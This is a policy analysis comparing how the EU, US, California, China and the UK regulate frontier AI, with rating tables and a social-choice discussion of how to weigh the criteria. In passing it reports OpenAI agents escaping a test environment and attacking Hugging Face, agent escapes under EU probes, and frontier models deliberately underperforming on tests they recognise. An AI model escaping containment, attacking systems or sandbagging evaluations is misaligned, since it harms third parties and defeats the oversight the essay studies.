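One way to ease a conflict between two aims is to give them to separate offices. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed this for Britain in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because Parliament can hold them to account, and the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator would enforce the rules and could pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service.

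The case for keeping the testers out of enforcement is older. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by the Tony Blair Institute and others in industry, academia and civil society, argued that becoming a regulator would threaten the UK AI Safety Institute's standing as a trusted technical body. American aviation follows the same logic, with NASA collecting safety reports that pilots might not send to the FAA, their regulator.

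Separating promotion from safety regulation can also remove a motive for leniency. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety, and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The FRONTIER Act would partly recreate the old arrangement, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote American business. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's alternative, an independent AI safety agency.

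However, restructuring a regulator doesn't by itself make it competent. The US Minerals Management Service collected billions of dollars in oil and gas revenue while policing the safety of offshore rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department split it into three. In 2016 the GAO reported that the reorganisation of the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

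The main drawback of separation is that the bodies may fail to act together. From 1997 Britain's Treasury, Bank of England and Financial Services Authority shared responsibility for financial stability. In 2007 customers rushed to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, the first run on a British bank in more than a century. A parliamentary committee criticised the system's unclear leadership, and the government later moved bank supervision back to the Bank of England. The proposal for AI also divides responsibility among ministers, an expert institution and a regulator. If a warning has to pass through three handovers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of happening in time, it has only a 73 per cent chance of getting through in time.

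Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different actors already hold the abilities to build, check and stop frontier models, and that no structure connects them. A law could connect them by setting a deadline for each handover and naming the body that acts if another doesn't respond. That body would then hold some of the concentrated power that the separation removed.

### Emergency rules with a set trigger

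A country could also use gentle rules most of the time and stricter ones in an emergency. In ordinary periods, developers might report confidentially and get a hearing before any restriction. If an independent evaluator confirmed a particular danger, officials could order an immediate halt, which a court would review within two days. Because the law would set the trigger in advance, officials couldn't gain the stronger powers just by declaring an emergency.

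Stock exchanges use automatic triggers of this kind. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 per cent, which happened four times in March 2020. China introduced a similar rule on 4 January 2016. It ended trading early on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before the cut-off, and regulators withdrew it.

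Developers near a trigger might also avoid the test that would set it off, or release a model just before the rules tightened. Mehta points to evidence that some frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, which could distort the results. He would base most controls on recent averages, so that developers gain little by staying just below a line, and suddenly tighten the rules when a test result crosses a level declared in advance.

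Emergency rules for AI could also become permanent if they are triggered by a level of capability. A stock-market trigger doesn't have this problem because share prices recover, but each generation of models is usually more capable than the last, so every new model may eventually exceed the threshold. A better trigger would be a danger that the developer's safeguards don't yet control, because the emergency would end once the safeguards worked. Officials would have to judge whether they worked, which would restore some of the discretion that a fixed trigger removes.

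### Tiers by danger

Putting models into tiers saves scarce staff by concentrating them where a failure would be worst. The existing laws do this with computing power and revenue. Mehta proposes a measure he calls effective compute-at-risk:

compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the effective amount used to train the model. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems.

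Suppose one model used 10^26 operations, has an autonomy of 0.9, and has a reach of only 0.01 because it is still in a test environment. It scores 9 × 10^23. Another used 4 × 10^25 operations, has an autonomy of 0.5, and has a reach of 0.8 because it serves many customers. It scores 1.6 × 10^25, about 18 times as much. A regulator that relied on these scores would watch the weaker model much more closely. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test environment, so their official reach would have been close to zero until they escaped.

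Mehta anticipates this and sets a minimum reach for highly capable models. With a minimum of 0.2, the first model would score 1.8 × 10^25 and move ahead of the second. But someone has to choose that minimum, and developers would lobby over it. Tiers also leave models in the lower levels with little oversight, so a misclassified model can go unnoticed for a long time.

### How existing regimes compare

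A law can look better on paper than in its enforcement. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, but by early December it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information about their agents' escapes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission was planning formal proceedings. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Act exempts some research and that lawyers dispute how far it applies to such incidents.

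The companies had reported incidents to the Commission. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that her officials had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, so a stronger reporting duty would not have revealed everything.

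Britain relies more on persuasion. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has created a cabinet committee on AI and asked developers to be transparent and to work with the AI Security Institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The tables below rate five regimes on the twelve criteria. "Strong" means a regime has a working means of meeting the criterion, "partial" means there is a large gap in it, and "weak" means the regime has little or no means of meeting the criterion. The ratings are judgements, and each comes with one piece of evidence so that readers can dispute it. The last row rates proposals, mainly the July text of the FRONTIER Act, as if they were already law. This favors them, because nobody has yet seen how they fail in practice.

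| | Power to halt | Protection from state abuse | Protection from capture | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Partial: can order a model off the market, but may not reach internal use | Partial: courts review orders, but the legal test is loose | Partial: business and non-commercial members co-chair the Act's advisory forum | Partial: large fines, but no formal case by early December |
| US federal practice | Partial: export controls took two models offline, on doubtful legal grounds | Partial: a court blocked the Pentagon's retaliation after four weeks | Weak: allowed H200 sales to China after months of Nvidia lobbying | Weak: missing an accord deadline breaks no law |
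| California | Weak: SB 53 has no halting order | Strong: officials must sue to impose a fine | Partial: legislators dropped compulsory audits to meet opponents' concerns | Partial: can sue, but SB 53 fines stop at $1 million per violation |
| China | Partial: public-facing models that could sway opinion need an assessment before release | Weak: models must uphold core socialist values | Partial: a state-backed industry alliance oversees safety pledges | Partial: registration is compulsory, but guidance on catastrophic risk is not |
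| UK | Weak: no statutory power to stop a frontier model | Strong: the AI Security Institute can't penalise developers | Partial: the institute needs developers' goodwill | Weak: developers can refuse a test |
| Proposed US and Californian designs | Strong: Commerce could stop training, internal use or release | Partial: up to 45 days before ordinary court review | Partial: developers would hire their own verifiers, but only licensed ones | Strong: up to $10 million a day for defying a halt |

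| | Government access to information | Security against leaks | Public accountability | Candid reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Strong: code signatories hand over full model reports | Partial: intruders entered other Commission systems in October | Partial: the public gets summaries, and only where necessary | Partial: reports admit no wrongdoing, but the press broke some cases first |
| US federal practice | Partial: testers see what developers agree to share | Weak: an intruder read a bank regulator's emails for about 20 months | Weak: Commerce did not publish its June directive | Weak: the AI testing office can't require incident reports |
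| California | Partial: receives only summaries of internal risk | Partial: public-records requests don't reach incident reports | Strong: developers must publish frameworks and model reports | Partial: the duty to report missed the Hugging Face attack |
| China | Partial: registration mainly serves checks on content and security | Weak: a hacker offered a vast Shanghai police database for sale in 2022 | Weak: DeepSeek reportedly tested for self-replication but published no results | Partial: compulsory reports mainly concern content and security |
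| UK | Partial: the institute tests models with consent | Partial: attackers recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions | Partial: MPs question developers in hearings | Weak: no duty to report incidents or near misses |
| Proposed US and Californian designs | Strong: verifiers would have continuous access to records | Partial: state attorneys general could also receive incident reports | Partial: Homeland Security would report shutdown orders to Congress | Partial: covers near misses, but daily fines could deter late confessions |

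| | Uniformity | Room for experiment | Adaptability | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Strong: one set of model rules for 27 countries | Weak: countries generally can't add restrictions | Strong: the Commission can change the compute threshold | Partial: model rules survived the 2026 revision, but high-risk rules slipped |
| US federal practice | Weak: three states have their own frontier laws | Partial: states can differ, but a federal task force may sue them | Strong: a president can change an executive order alone | Weak: Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day |
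| California | Partial: shares a template with New York and Illinois | Strong: SB 813 sets up a voluntary audit scheme | Weak: officials can only recommend a new definition | Partial: repeal takes a statute, but Congress could override the law |
| China | Strong: national measures apply everywhere | Partial: Shenzhen and Shanghai passed their own AI rules in 2022 | Strong: officials updated the national safety framework within a year | Partial: the main rules have been "interim" since 2023 |
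| UK | Partial: general law is national, but each regulator applies it separately | Partial: regulators can try different approaches | Partial: the institute can change its tests, but has no rules to update | Weak: the institute has no statute behind it |
| Proposed US and Californian designs | Partial: the revised bill would leave stricter state laws in place | Partial: states could be stricter but not laxer | Partial: Commerce could raise the compute threshold but not lower it | Strong: only Congress could repeal a federal statute |

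On these ratings, no existing regime matches another on every criterion and beats it on at least one. The EU comes closest, matching or beating both China and American federal practice on eleven criteria and falling behind only on room for experiment. Someone who thinks national rules shouldn't leave room for experiment would therefore rate the EU above both.

China also matches or beats American federal practice on eleven criteria, and falls behind only on protection from state abuse. Most people in democracies would consider that one difference decisive, so counting criteria is a poor way to choose a regime. The UK scores well on protection from abuse because its testers have almost no power that could be abused.

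### Why adding up the ratings doesn't settle it

With two points for each strong rating and one for each partial rating, the EU scores 14, California 13, China 11, the UK 9 and US federal practice 6. The proposals would score 16. If public accountability and protection from state abuse count double, California scores 17 and the EU 16. Equal weighting is also a value judgment, because it assumes that leaks matter as much as catastrophes.

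A legislature might try to avoid weighting the criteria by comparing regimes in pairs and choosing whichever does better on more of them, but this method can also fail. Suppose it is considering three hypothetical regimes. Under the official regime, a minister can halt a model immediately. Under the court regime, only a judge can halt a model, and no other agency may act. Under the voluntary regime, the government tests models by agreement and has no special power to halt them.

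| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to halt | Official | Court | Voluntary |
| Protection from state abuse | Court | Voluntary | Official |
| Candid reporting | Voluntary | Official | Court |

The rankings are plausible, if debatable. The voluntary regime protects developers less than the court regime because officials without a proper power may improvise one, as they did in June. Reports are most candid under the voluntary regime, because the testers can't punish anybody, and least candid under the court regime, because a report may become evidence at a hearing.

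The official regime beats the court regime on power to halt and candid reporting. The court regime beats the voluntary regime on power to halt and protection from abuse. But the voluntary regime beats the official one on protection from abuse and candid reporting, so no regime beats both of the others. If legislators compare two regimes at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome. If they first choose between the official and court regimes and then compare the winner with the voluntary regime, the voluntary regime wins. If they start with the court and voluntary regimes, the official regime wins.

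The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles among voters in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes far beyond pairwise voting. If criteria take the place of voters, his theorem concerns any method of combining their rankings into one overall ranking. With at least three regimes to compare, and at least two criteria, no method can meet all of these conditions:

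- It works for every possible set of rankings, and its overall ranking never runs in a circle.
- If one regime is better than another on every criterion, it comes out ahead overall.
- The order of any two regimes depends only on how the criteria rank those two, and not on what other regimes are available.
- No single criterion always decides the result, whatever the others show.

The philosopher Samir Okasha applied the theorem in this way to scientists who choose between theories by their accuracy, simplicity and other virtues. Michael Morreau objected that voters can change their minds, but the facts fix how each criterion ranks the options, so a method needn't handle every imaginable pattern. His objection is a good one here, because the EU wins every pairwise comparison among the five real regimes in the tables, and so no circle prevents a winner. The result still depends on how the list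 of criteria is written. The EU beats California by only four criteria to three, with five ties, so splitting one of California's winning criteria into two would make the contest a draw.

When criteria conflict, the usual solution is to measure how much better one regime is than another on each criterion, as well as which is better. Amartya Sen showed that these measurements aren't enough. The scales also have to be comparable, so that a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another. For AI, that means deciding how much extra risk of state abuse is worth accepting for a given reduction in the risk from a dangerous model.

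### An uncontrolled model or an uncontrolled state

Many of the twelve criteria matter mostly because they affect a few outcomes. Access to information and candid reporting, for example, help officials catch a dangerous model. A legislator can therefore simplify the choice by asking how each regime changes the chances of two disasters, an uncontrollable model and an uncontrollable government. These ten-year chances are invented.

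| | Uncontrolled model | Uncontrolled state |
|---|---|---|
| Official regime | 2% | 6% |
| Court regime | 3% | 2% |
| Voluntary regime | 6% | 3% |

Let M be the harm from an uncontrolled model and S the harm from an uncontrolled state. The official regime has a lower expected loss than the court regime when

0.02M + 0.06S < 0.03M + 0.02S

which means M > 4S. Somebody who believes that a rogue model could kill everyone, while even a tyranny would eventually end, may well think M is more than four times S. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Somebody who fears that AI could make a dictatorship permanent might consider the two harms about equal and choose the court regime.

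The voluntary regime does worse than the court regime on both outcomes, so its more candid reports would justify choosing it only if they prevented more disasters than the table assumes. If candour cut the chance of an uncontrolled model under the voluntary regime from 6 to 2 per cent, that regime would be better than the official regime for everyone, and better than the court regime for anyone who feared the model more than the state.

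The two disasters are also connected, because an official whom nobody can check might halt a critic's safe model and leave an ally's dangerous one running. If that raised the chance of an uncontrolled model under the official regime from 2 to 3 per cent, the regime would lose its only advantage over the court regime, and even people who feared only rogue AI would have no reason to prefer it.
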